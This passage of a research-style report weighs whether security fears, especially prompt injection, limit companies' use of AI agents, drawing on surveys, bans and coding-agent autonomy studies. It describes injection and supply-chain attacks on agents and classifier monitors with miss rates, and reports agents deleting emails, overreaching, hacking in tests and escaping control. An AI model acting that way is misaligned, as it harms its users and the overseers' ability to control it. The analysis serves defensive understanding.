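The survey covered 10,018 leaders in 15 countries between June and September 2025. McKinsey's *Building the AI-powered organization* shows that regulatory, ethical or legal concerns were a barrier for 41 to 48 percent of respondents, depending on the region. Concerns about AI itself, such as bias, intellectual property and job replacement, were a barrier for 44 to 47 percent. Change management and silos came third everywhere, at 39 or 40 percent. McKinsey's *How to close the agentic adoption gap*, the article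 that SecureWorld discusses, claims only that they outranked inadequate technology infrastructure, and the chart supports this.

The survey asked about AI at scale, not agents specifically, and security is not one of the six barriers in the chart. A manager who feared a leak would have had to choose regulatory, ethical or legal concerns, or perhaps concerns about AI itself. The results therefore don't show how much managers worry about security.

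Organisational obstacles could still be what actually limits companies' use of agents. If three departments of the manufacturer keep their own supplier lists, the invoice agent can't match a bill to the ledger, however well it resists attackers. In a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, only 16 percent of respondents said their business processes were ready for agents. McKinsey says employees hesitate to rely on agents because they expect to be blamed when an agent is wrong. A fifth of the respondents in Tinkoff and colleagues' survey said running costs had limited their company's use of AI. That is better evidence of a real constraint than a list of worries, because it describes something the company had done.

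McKinsey and Deloitte also stand to gain from this explanation, because consultancies earn money by helping companies redesign processes and build skills and adoption. McKinsey recommends that companies spend three dollars on redesigning processes and five on building skills and adoption for every dollar they spend on agent technology. A reader who discounts Okta's figures because Okta sells access controls should discount McKinsey's and Deloitte's too.

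### Companies that use no AI

Official statistics avoid sponsor bias, but most cover AI in general rather than agents. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asked companies that had considered AI why they did not use it. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the AI Council at the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (BCCI), gives the 2025 results for companies with at least ten employees. Of these, 70 percent cited a lack of expertise, 54 percent legal uncertainty, and 53 percent concern about breaching data protection and privacy. Only 18 percent said that AI was not useful to them. The share citing data protection had risen by about four percentage points since 2024, while the share citing expertise had barely changed.

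These percentages describe only 11.1 percent of companies. As a share of all companies covered, the 70 percent who lacked expertise become 7.76 percent. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports shares of all companies, which is why its figures look so different. Among all companies with 250 or more employees, 10.32 percent named lack of expertise and 9.31 percent named data protection. Among those with 50 to 249 employees, the figures were 10.51 and 7.95 percent. Large companies, which are expanding their use of agents fastest, thus named data protection almost as often as lack of expertise. Lack of knowledge was also a common reason in Germany in 2024, where 71 percent of companies that had considered AI but not adopted it named it, against 28 percent that named cost (Destatis, *Reasons against the use of artificial intelligence technologies, by employment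 size class*).

American answers look different mainly because the question reached different companies. The Census Bureau added questions about AI to its regular business survey between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 businesses responded, roughly 10 percent of those approached (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*). In North Carolina, companies that did not plan to adopt AI most often said that it was "not applicable" to their business, and the second most common reason was a lack of knowledge about what AI can do (NC Department of Commerce, *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*). Eurostat's question would have missed most such companies, because a business that sees no use for AI rarely considers adopting it.

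Small changes in the wording of survey questions also matter. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether a company used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking whether it used AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A company that used AI only to write advertisements could reasonably have changed its answer from no to yes without changing how it used AI.

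These statistics suggest that most businesses that don't use AI avoid it for reasons other than security. In the United States, between 17 and 20 percent of businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). But a company that has found no use for a chatbot has no agent whose permissions it could restrict. The second premise is about companies that already have agents or want them, and almost none of those are among the businesses that gave reasons for not using AI.

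### How the question shapes the answer

The surveys differ in several ways at once, as the table shows.

| Survey | Who answered | When | Subject of the question | Leading result | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apono, in 24x7 | Cybersecurity leaders | 2026 report | Whether security and data concerns slowed agent projects, added reviews or cut scope | Yes, 98% | Sells access management |
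| Okta | 150 IT and security decision-makers | January 2026 | Whether security concerns slow adoption of agents | Yes, 69% | Sells identity software |
| McKinsey, trust survey | About 500 organisations, through governance, risk and AI investment staff | December 2025 to January 2026 | Barriers to fully scaling agents | Security and risk, nearly two-thirds | Consultancy |
| Dynatrace, in SecurityBrief UK | 919 senior leaders at large companies | Published January 2026 | Barriers to wider use of agents | Security, privacy or compliance, 52% | Sells monitoring software |
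| Docker | More than 800 developers and decision-makers | Published by March 2026 | Top blocker when building agents | Security, 40% | Sells container software |
| Pan and colleagues | 29 builders of deployed agents | July to October 2025 | Ranking of five groups of challenges | Core technical performance, 38% | University and company researchers |
| McKinsey, organisations survey | 10,018 leaders | June to September 2025 | Barriers to AI at scale | Regulatory, ethical or legal concerns, 41–48% by region | Consultancy |
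| Eurostat, in AI Council at BCCI | EU companies that considered AI and don't use it | 2025 | Reasons for not using AI | Lack of expertise, 70% | Public agency |

In surveys about agents, security tends to rank higher as an obstacle the closer respondents' work is to security. Their jobs probably explain some of this, but the surveys word their questions too differently to show how much. A security officer sees the projects that the company delayed, while an engineer with a working agent sees one that it allowed. Both may describe their experience accurately, so a company's answer could depend on which of them responds.

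The surveys' answer options also group the four worries behind "security" differently. Dynatrace combined security, privacy and compliance in one answer. Pan and colleagues put privacy under compliance, manipulation under system integration and the agent's own unreliability under core technical performance. A finance director who feared that the invoice agent would pay the wrong supplier by mistake could therefore count towards "security and risk" in McKinsey's survey but towards technical performance in that of Pan and colleagues. This means the two results disagree less than they appear to.

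### Prompt injection on its own

Among these studies, only Okta's lists prompt injection as a separate concern in its reported results, where it ranked below data leakage and over-privileged access. Docker says organisations are increasingly watching for injection but gives no figure. The categories overlap, because injection is one way for data to leak and excessive access makes an injection more damaging, so Okta's ranking doesn't necessarily show that buyers worry about injection less than security researchers do. A security officer who feared that an email like the one in EchoLeak would extract data from an executive's mailbox might well have chosen leakage, since the company would have to explain the leak to its customers.

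The surveys show that security worries are common among companies with agent projects, and that some of these companies delay or shrink projects because of them. In Apono's survey, which probably overstates the problem, about a fifth reported significant delays or reduced scope. Apono asked about security and data concerns of every kind, so an unknown part of that fifth would remain even if outsiders could no longer manipulate agents. The surveys therefore give no useful minimum for the effect of prompt injection alone, which could still be large in the few tasks where an agent reads strangers' messages and can move money.

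A better survey question would ask whether companies would give an agent a specific permission if it had a specific defence. For example, a survey could ask finance directors whether they would let an agent change suppliers' bank details if independent tests showed that it resisted forged invoices, then check a year later whether those with such a defence had done so. Okta came closest to asking the initial question. It asked about Cross App Access, a protocol it promotes that lets companies approve, limit and revoke an agent's connections to other software, and 95 percent of respondents said it would improve their confidence in deploying AI. But it is easier to express confidence than to grant a permission, and the protocol controls what an agent can reach without making the agent harder to fool.

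Even a well-worded survey question would record only what managers believe their company allows. In a survey for AvePoint, Osterman Research found that 17.6 percent of organisations could not tell whether employees were using unapproved AI tools, up from 6.3 percent a year earlier. In those companies, a manager who says security is holding back AI may be describing a limit that some employees already ignore.

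## Which permissions and tasks companies withhold

The permissions companies give their agents are better evidence for the second premise than the reasons managers give in surveys. Companies restrict agents in six main ways. They make an agent read-only, confine it to the access rights of the employee it works for, limit it to an approved list of tools, require a person to approve its actions, stop it from sending anything outside the company, or ban it. Each restriction reduces the work an agent can do, and several protect less against theft than a buyer might expect.

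### Six limits on the accounts-payable agent

A read-only agent can look things up but cannot change a record, pay a bill or send a message. The invoice agent could still open each invoice, compare it with the ledger and show the clerk a list of mismatches. The clerk would have to write to the suppliers and pass the bills to the finance team. Read-only access is meant to stop the agent from sending data out, but it does so only if the company also blocks less obvious routes, such as the web address in EchoLeak. The agent still has access to private data and untrusted content, and a forged invoice could still distort the list the clerk sees.

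Companies can prevent leaks between colleagues by limiting an agent to the permissions of the person it works for. Gee Rittenhouse of the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, recommend this in guidance described in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. They advise companies to apply the user's permissions when the agent retrieves data and to filter the results before they reach the model. Telling the model in its standing instructions to respect those permissions is not enough, because someone can get it to ignore those instructions.

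This limit prevents almost no work, since the clerk could never have seen more than that herself. It also does little against the forged invoice. An accounts clerk may look up every supplier's bank details, so an agent with her rights can too, and all three conditions for theft remain. A tighter version would let the agent read only the ledger entry of the supplier whose invoice it is processing. In joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other agencies favour this kind of limit, which confines access to the exact resources, operations and period that a job needs. A forged invoice would then expose one supplier's details instead of several hundred. But the agent could no longer check whether two suppliers share a bank account, which can be a sign of fraud, because that requires the whole ledger.

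A company can list the tools an agent may use and block all others. Rittenhouse and Johnson call this default refusal the most critical design pattern for securing agents. It still works after an attacker has fooled the model, because separate software decides which tool calls to allow. But the list removes one of the three conditions only if the agent can do its task without the tool that supplies that condition. The invoice agent needs the mailbox, the ledger and outgoing email, so a list that permits only those three would block a web browser but leave the theft possible.

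Rules about how the agent may use a tool achieve more. An email tool that accepts only addresses already in the ledger stops the agent from emailing strangers, but a dishonest supplier could still receive the data, as could a criminal who had taken over a real supplier's mailbox. The agent also could not reply to a new supplier until somebody added the address. Somebody would have to keep the list current too, which Salesforce failed to do before ForcedLeak.

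Human approval puts a check between the agent and its action, though it removes none of the three conditions. The six agencies recommend it wherever an error would have serious consequences, such as when an action would reset a system, delete critical records or send data out of the network. They want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Rittenhouse and Johnson would send every high-impact action to a person for approval, however confident the model is, and let low-impact actions run unattended when its confidence is high.

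Approval works only if the approver pays attention. Suppose the invoice agent proposes 200 emails and ledger entries a day. A clerk who spends five minutes on each would need almost 17 hours. At 15 seconds each, she would finish in 50 minutes but would probably miss a forged invoice with plausible figures. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) warns that approvals can degrade under time pressure or "approval fatigue" and create a false sense of safety.

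Forbidding the agent to message outsiders stops it from leaking data, provided that the company also blocks its web requests. The agent can still match invoices, write to the finance team and draft questions for the clerk to send. If reading and comparing take up most of the clerk's day, this probably saves the clerk more time than any other protection against data theft, because the clerk takes back only the sending. A forged invoice could still cost the company money by getting the agent to add a false bill to the payment list.

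Banning an agent removes all three conditions, but also all the work the agent could do. Companies have mostly banned agents that were already on employees' computers before anyone had decided what those agents should be allowed to do.

### Tasks that need all three conditions

Some office tasks work just as well when a company withholds one of the three conditions, but others need all three. The table classifies eight tasks as they are usually set up, though a company could design any of them differently.

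| Task | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out | What the company can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer staff questions about internal policies | Yes | No | No | Outside content and outside messages |
| Compile a sales report from internal figures | Yes | No | No | Outside content and outside messages |
| Research competitors on the public web | No | Yes | Yes | Access to company files |
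| Rank job applications | Yes | Yes | No | Outside messages, though a candidate could still manipulate the ranking |
| Draft replies to customers for an employee to send | Yes | Yes | No | Sending |
| Answer customers' questions about orders unattended | Yes | Yes | Yes | None of the three |
| Check invoices and write to suppliers about errors | Yes | Yes | Yes | None of the three |
| Book business travel on outside websites | Yes | Yes | Yes | None of the three |

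A company that insists on removing a condition must give up the last three tasks or hand part of each back to an employee. In customer service, the agent would draft replies and an employee would read and send them. The company keeps much of the saving on each message, but it can't answer customers overnight without a night shift.

A company that can't remove a condition can sometimes narrow it. An agent that answers questions about orders could be limited to the records of the customer who is writing, so an attacker who fooled it would get only his own order history. This works if ordinary software verifies the customer's identity before the agent retrieves anything. The same check would have stopped the Instagram takeovers. Narrowing works less well for invoices, because an email that claims to come from a supplier may come from somebody else.

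### How far companies let agents act alone

In May and June 2025, Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers responsible for business software at organisations with at least 250 employees. Only 15 percent were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents, which need no human oversight, while 75 percent were piloting or deploying some kind of agent or had already deployed one. At least four in five of the respondents with agents were therefore not considering full autonomy.

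The survey is strong evidence that companies withhold autonomy from agents, but weaker evidence that they do so for fear of outsiders. Seventy-four percent regarded agents as a new way for attackers to get in, but Gartner attributes the reluctance to a lack of trust in vendors' security, governance and protection against hallucinations (plausible but false output), and to doubts about the companies' own readiness. Most of these obstacles would remain even if outsiders could no longer manipulate agents. Only 19 percent had high or complete trust in their vendor's protection against hallucinations, and only 13 percent strongly agreed that they had the right governance in place.

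Gartner also asked respondents where agents would have the most impact, and 64 percent put analytics and business intelligence in their top three, 55 percent customer service and 39 percent office productivity. An analytics agent can often work on internal figures alone, so its owner can keep outside content away from it without losing much. A company that refuses to combine the three conditions gives up more in customer service.

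The consultancy KPMG has more recent figures from its quarterly polls of executives at large American companies. In the *AI Quarterly Q1 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026), 43 percent had identified high-risk uses in which agents may not make decisions alone. KPMG reported in September that the share was 49 percent by the third quarter. The rise may be due to chance. The *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) had 204 respondents, and if the other two polls were about as large, two random samples could easily differ by six points. The first-quarter question also asked how companies would manage the risk from agents over the next six to twelve months, so some of the 43 percent may have been describing plans.

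The other half of the companies had not necessarily given their agents broad permissions. A company whose agents only summarise documents has no need to specify uses in which they may not act. Companies that do rule out some uses are not necessarily more restrictive overall, since doing so may make managers willing to approve others. The share of companies with agents rose from 53 to 62 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, although KPMG describes this group in one place as deploying agents and in another as "building, testing, or deploying" them.

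Restrictions and use also grew together in 2025. In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2025), the share of companies that denied agents access to sensitive data without human oversight rose from 45 to 63 percent in one quarter, while agent deployment rose from 33 to 42 percent. In the last quarter of the year, the share with that restriction was 60 percent. Companies that have just deployed an agent have a reason to write such a rule, so the rise in restrictions may reflect growing use and is not evidence that companies were becoming more afraid.

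In KPMG's polls for the first two quarters of 2026, the most common form of oversight was to have a person validate an agent's outputs without overseeing each action or decision. Fifty-seven percent of companies did this in the first quarter and 52 percent in the second. Such a check would not have stopped the theft through the invoice agent. The clerk would review the finished list of bills at the end of the day, when the agent might already have emailed the ledger to a stranger, and the list might look normal. This kind of review protects against careless work, which suggests that many companies designed it with mistakes in mind.

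The departments where companies put agents don't match the three conditions closely either. In the 2025 survey, 95 percent reported agents in technology or IT, 89 percent in operations, 66 percent in risk, 45 percent in finance, 18 percent in marketing and sales, and 2 percent in human resources. Security concerns could explain the low figure for human resources, since personnel files are sensitive, but the accounts that finance agents read are sensitive too. Marketing also ranked near the bottom, even though an agent there can do much of its work with public material. Differences in technical skill and in how easily staff can check the work may explain the order just as well.

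### Uniform limits and graded limits

Gartner argued in May 2026 that many companies restrict the wrong agents. It sorted agents into four levels of autonomy, and the invoice agent could sit at any of them:

1. An agent that observes has read-only access to defined sources and shows its output only to the person who asked. It could summarise an invoice for the clerk.
2. An agent that advises also has read-only access, but drafts messages or proposes actions that people carry out. It could write the email to the supplier, which the clerk would send.
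3. An agent that acts with approval can send messages or change records after a person has approved each action.
4. An agent that acts autonomously works within set limits, and people review exceptions, logs and overall results. It could query suppliers all day, and the clerk would look only at the unusual cases.

Gartner criticizes companies for treating agents as either locked down or fully trusted. Applying one set of controls to every agent over-restricts the simple ones, which slows projects and drives employees to build agents without approval. It can also leave the most autonomous agents with too few controls. Gartner predicts that by 2027, 40 percent of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps discovered only after an incident. The press release gives no data for this forecast, and Gartner sells advice on the subject, so the figure is best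 read as an opinion. The criticism about simple agents is more useful here because it describes permissions that companies withhold without reducing risk much, and could grant without waiting for a better defence.

Gartner's advice for the lowest level may be too relaxed. It recommends lightweight controls there because the risk is "limited primarily to data exposure and output accuracy", but data exposure is the main risk for a company worried about theft. An observing agent that reads emails from strangers is safe only if its output reaches nobody except the user, and EchoLeak and SearchLeak both broke that condition.

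The official advice is more cautious. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) released the six agencies' guidance on May 1. The agencies recommend that companies restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, increase their access and autonomy in phases, and reverse the increase when something fails. They also ask companies to consider simpler solutions, including eliminating a low-value process instead of automating it. Until security practices and tests mature, the agencies want companies to prioritize containing risk and being able to reverse an agent's actions over efficiency.

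The phased approach could eventually allow the invoice agent, but the agencies consider current tests too immature to reliably validate agents' security, so a company would struggle to show that it was ready for the next phase. The guidance is not binding, and large companies already use agents more widely than it recommends. Nearly half of the companies in KPMG's 2025 survey had agents in finance.

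### Blocks on AI browsers and OpenClaw

An AI browser such as Perplexity's Comet or OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas includes an agent that can read web pages and act on them. If an employee is logged in to company systems in that browser, the agent can meet all three conditions even though nobody chose to combine them. In December 2025, Gartner's analysts wrote that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", as quoted in TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers*.

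Gartner's reasons for advising companies to block AI browsers went beyond prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists five risks. Two involve outsiders, who might inject instructions or use phishing sites to trick the browser into giving up passwords. The others are wrong actions caused by faulty reasoning, expensive mistakes in company purchasing, and employees getting the browser to complete their compulsory security training. Gartner recommended the block only until companies could manage the risks, so companies might lift it as defences improve. But a defence against injection alone would address only one of the five risks, and a company that had followed the advice would still have reasons to wait.

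Individual companies banned OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can take control of a personal computer. Wired reported in February 2026 that Jason Grad, who runs a technology startup, had told his 20 employees to keep the agent off company hardware and away from work accounts, according to Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*. A Meta executive told his team that they could lose their jobs if they put it on their regular work laptops. Headlines such as Attack of the Fanboy's *Meta bans OpenClaw over security fears* misreported this instruction to one team as a company-wide ban. Palazzolo's *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use* reported that government agencies and state-owned companies in China also warned employees against installing OpenClaw on office devices.

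The best-known OpenClaw accident involved no attacker. The agent began deleting emails in bulk from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta. A researcher told Fortune (2026) that these systems become both more interesting and more dangerous as people give them more access. A company that restricts OpenClaw to a few folders and forbids it to send anything removes most of the danger, but also most of the reason to use it.

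Some of the bans were provisional. Valere barred the agent from work devices, then began a 60-day study of possible safeguards. Cloud providers started offering OpenClaw as a hosted service even as Gartner declared the agent's cybersecurity risk unacceptable, according to The Register's *Clouds rush to deliver OpenClaw-as-a-service offerings*. Palazzolo reported that Nvidia and several startups were working on safer versions for companies. The sellers evidently expected some buyers to pay for the same agent with better protection. This modestly supports the fifth premise, though the sellers' expectations don't show what buyers later did.

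### Tighter limits after July 2026

The clearest sign that companies tightened their limits on agents after the attack on Hugging Face comes from American banks. All the major US banks use agents, in areas including payments and wealth management. Several large and mid-sized banks set up internal teams to study how OpenAI's models had escaped and whether their own systems had similar weaknesses, according to Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*. Four unnamed people familiar with the matter said banks were limiting what their agents could reach, for example by separating them from critical systems. One of them said banks were also limiting how long agents could work and preparing to keep operations running if they had to shut an agent down.

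One of these people said the incident had a chilling effect on banks' adoption of the latest models. No bank had suffered such an incident itself. The account is unusually direct evidence because it describes what the banks did after a particular event. However, it has no numbers, and three of the sources said some of the controls already existed and the banks had tested, reinforced or extended them.

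No outsider had manipulated OpenAI's agents, so a filter that caught every forged invoice would not address the fear that led to the banks' new limits, although the limits would also reduce the damage from such an invoice. ITPro's *After OpenAI-Hugging Face, how do IT leaders need to change the way* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards that its own agents had hacked companies during tests. Anthropic noted that those agents had run without the safeguards it applies to models on general release. The banks may therefore have restricted commercial agents partly because of how experimental ones behaved.

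Banks are also a special case because they already had strict systems for managing employees' access, which they extended to agents. They were already blocking other companies' agents from operating inside customers' accounts before July. For companies outside banking, KPMG's third-quarter poll comes closest to a before-and-after comparison, and it shows little alarm. The share of leaders confident that they could manage AI risks at scale rose from 57 to 73 percent in a quarter. KPMG published the poll in September, and some respondents may have answered before the July attack became widely known.

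### Agents that employees set up themselves

This evidence may overstate the limits on agents, because employees can ignore them. Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) called the proposed block futile because the technology had already spread throughout companies. If that is right, a company's policy is a poor guide to what its agents can do.

Nudge Security sells software for finding unapproved tools. Among its customers with at least one AI agent, the median had seven, and about 44 percent had more than ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026). The agents often ran on the credentials of the employee who had built them. An agent built by a sales manager could reach whatever the manager could reach, and might keep that access after the manager changed jobs. The company's logs would show the manager's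 name for actions the agent had taken.

Many of the connections also bypass the company's defences. When an employee clicks "allow" so that an AI tool can read her email, she links two cloud services, and the data never crosses the company's network, where filters could inspect it. The link lasts until somebody revokes it. In 2025 attackers stole tokens that customers had granted to Drift's AI chat tool and used them, without any prompt injection, to take data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce systems.

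Nudge's figures do not show how many of these agents broke a rule. Some companies encourage employees to build agents, and an agent that uses an employee's credentials may have full approval. Nudge's customers are also companies worried enough to buy its product. The data is therefore good evidence that employees can easily get around a limit, but much weaker evidence of how often they do.

Even if many employees evaded the rules, the second premise would still partly hold, because an employee can pass on only the access she has. The accounts clerk could connect her mailbox to an unapproved agent, and since she can also look up the ledger, she could recreate all three conditions for theft. But she couldn't let the agent release payments if the bank requires a second person to approve each one. Employees can easily evade bans and tool lists for reading, drafting and searching, but evasion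 is hard where the company's other software enforces the limit. The tasks companies can effectively withhold are therefore mostly those that move money or change shared records, and those that must run under the company's own name without an employee behind them.

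## Why coding agents spread despite the risk

Coding agents have spread even though they are among the business agents most exposed to data theft. A coding agent writes and changes software on a programmer's instructions, often from the programmer's own computer. It can read private data, including the company's source code and any passwords stored alongside it. It also reads untrusted content, such as web pages, bug reports from strangers and packages of other people's code. It can send data out with an ordinary web request.

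These agents have spread quickly despite meeting all three conditions. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, studied use up to April 2026 and reported that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, had more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code's users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

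### How much autonomy users grant

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the most detailed study of what people let coding agents do. In Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions. On its public API, which other companies' software uses to call Claude, it could see only single tool calls, so it took a random sample of 998,481. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the data, so Claude classified it.

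New users of Claude Code, those with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching for trouble instead of approving each step.

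The rise from 20 to 40 percent may not mean that individual users came to trust the agent. The analysis covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it on February 18, 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the risk, or the tool, would have stopped using Claude Code long before. Anthropic also notes that Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some users may have needed time to change the setting. The data mixes hobby projects with paid work and doesn't show whether a user's employer had any say.

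The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1 percent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January. This growth in autonomy therefore came from a small number of very ambitious sessions.

The API data covers agents that other companies built. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls, and no other field for more than a few percent. About 80 percent of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a required approval. A person appeared to be involved in 73 percent of calls. Irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to make up only 0.8 percent of all actions.

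Anthropic treats its estimates of human oversight as upper bounds because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. When Claude found no human involvement, it was nearly always right, so at least a quarter of the calls probably ran without a person. But some customers may have people check the work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The sample also gives extra weight to jobs with many steps, which inflates coding's share.

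People were involved in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex. Anthropic says this is because people can't practically approve every step of a job that has hundreds of them.

The 0.8 percent figure is more reassuring about mistakes than about theft. A programmer can restore a deleted file, but a company can't take back a password once an agent has sent it out in a web request, and that request can look much like any other. Anthropic classified calls one at a time, so it could also miss a theft spread over several steps that each look harmless.

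### Why approval prompts wear out

As a safeguard, Claude Code originally asked users before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93 percent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. That rate doesn't prove that users stopped paying attention, since a careful user would also accept 93 percent if that share of the proposed actions were harmless. But someone with reason to refuse only one prompt in fourteen is prone to the approval fatigue that Gartner warned about. Programmers would develop it sooner than an accounts clerk because their agents take so many small steps.

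*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, to avoid answering hundreds of permission prompts per session. In 31, the prompt had not told the user enough to decide. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for example, but approving it lets any code in the script run. These reports concern accidents, not attacks, and they don't show how often accidents happen. They also don't prove that automatic approval makes accidents more likely, since a large share of all sessions run that way.

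Better explanations in permission prompts might help, but they also take longer to read. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that people may approve requests repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep working. Tools that use a person's past decisions to set future permissions could therefore mistake these approvals for trust. Participants also described agents that did more than anyone had asked while staying inside the folder they were allowed to use.

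### Sandboxes and automatic reviewers

Developers have tried to replace permission prompts in two ways. The first is to run the agent in a sandbox, where it can act without asking for approval. Anthropic describes its own sandbox as safe but laborious to maintain, because somebody has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. A programmer whose agent must download a package or test a live website will therefore keep making exceptions.

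The other way is to have a second model review the agent's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit the current project without review, since a programmer can inspect and reverse those edits. The second model, a classifier, decides whether to allow riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the web pages or files the agent has read, so an attacker's text in those pages or files can't influence it directly.

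A quick filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower check then reconsiders what it flagged. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 simulated data thefts.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Simulated thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
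| Filter followed by slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check cut needless blocks to about a twentieth but let through two to three times as many dangerous actions. Anthropic chose this second arrangement for its product, accepting more risk in return for fewer interruptions. The 17 percent miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so few that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to.

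When an action is blocked, the agent normally receives the reason and looks for a safer route. The user gets a prompt only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic recommends auto mode to people who would otherwise switch the prompts off, but concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

These results are weak evidence of how well the classifier would stop outside attackers. Anthropic tuned it mainly against overreach and honest mistakes, and the simulated thefts did not come from attackers who adapted to it. A separate probe scans what the agent reads for injected instructions and adds a warning when it finds any, but Anthropic published no detection rate for it alongside these figures.

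Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has a similar reviewer. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's classifier can open files in the workspace before deciding, so it can check the contents of a script as well as the command that runs it. It blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews, and about 7 percent of chats in Auto-review mode include at least one interruption. Some of Cursor's enterprise customers had previously seen about 40 percent of actions blocked.

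That comparison probably understates the change for those customers, because a chat contains many actions. If each action in a ten-action chat had a 40 percent chance of being blocked, independently of the others, more than 99 percent of such chats would have at least one block. But Cursor compared all its users with a few companies that had unusually strict settings. It also gave no figure for dangerous actions that the classifier missed, so the lower rate of interruptions doesn't show that the classifier catches them.

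*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, claims that screening actions by risk is the only method that promises both low fatigue and high security, and that nobody uses it in production. The second claim is out of date, because Auto mode and Auto-review both screen actions by risk and are now widely used. But as the 17 percent shows, the method has not yet delivered what it promises.

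### Does a defence buy autonomy?

Auto mode and Auto-review come closest so far to a direct test of the fifth premise, because developers added a defence and users then let agents do more without asking. But there was no control group, and several other things changed too.

Users were granting more autonomy before auto mode existed. In Anthropic's February study, whose sessions predate auto mode, over 40 percent of experienced users' sessions ran with no approvals. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better models can therefore explain some of the autonomy that might otherwise be credited to a defence.

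The vendors also changed the default settings. Auto mode was the default on three of Claude Code's plans in August 2026 and on every plan by November 12, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Cursor made Auto-review the default for new users. Programmers who never open the settings now get a more autonomous agent, so use of these modes is poor evidence of what buyers want. The configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health records, still starts with manual approval. That exception is consistent with the second premise, but the legal duty might explain it even if there were no attackers.

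A company whose programmers see fewer approval prompts has not necessarily given its agents more access. The agent on a programmer's laptop can reach the same files in auto mode as it could before. A better test would give the classifier to some companies at random, withhold it from others, and check a few months later which had connected their agents to live databases or customer records.

### Two attacks and the growth that followed

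Attackers have already tried to exploit coding agents. In July 2025 an outsider inserted an instruction to delete users' files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant. Amazon withdrew the release and said that no customer's resources were affected. In August attackers published tampered versions of Nx, a widely used software build tool, that stole access keys from developers' computers. The malicious code also searched for valuable files by running any coding agents it found there with their approval prompts switched off.

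Both attacks used a coding agent's access against its owner, though they differed somewhat from the forged invoice attack. The Amazon attacker altered the product, and the Nx attackers were already running code on the victim's machine before they used the agent. The Nx attackers also benefited from the option to skip approvals.

The overall figures show no sign that users pulled back. Everyone in Anthropic's analysis of automatic approval had signed up after both attacks. Claude Code's run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, passed $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion in February 2026, according to the investment site inter.capital. These totals can't show whether the victims tightened their settings, and many new users had probably never heard of either incident.

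### What buyers complain about

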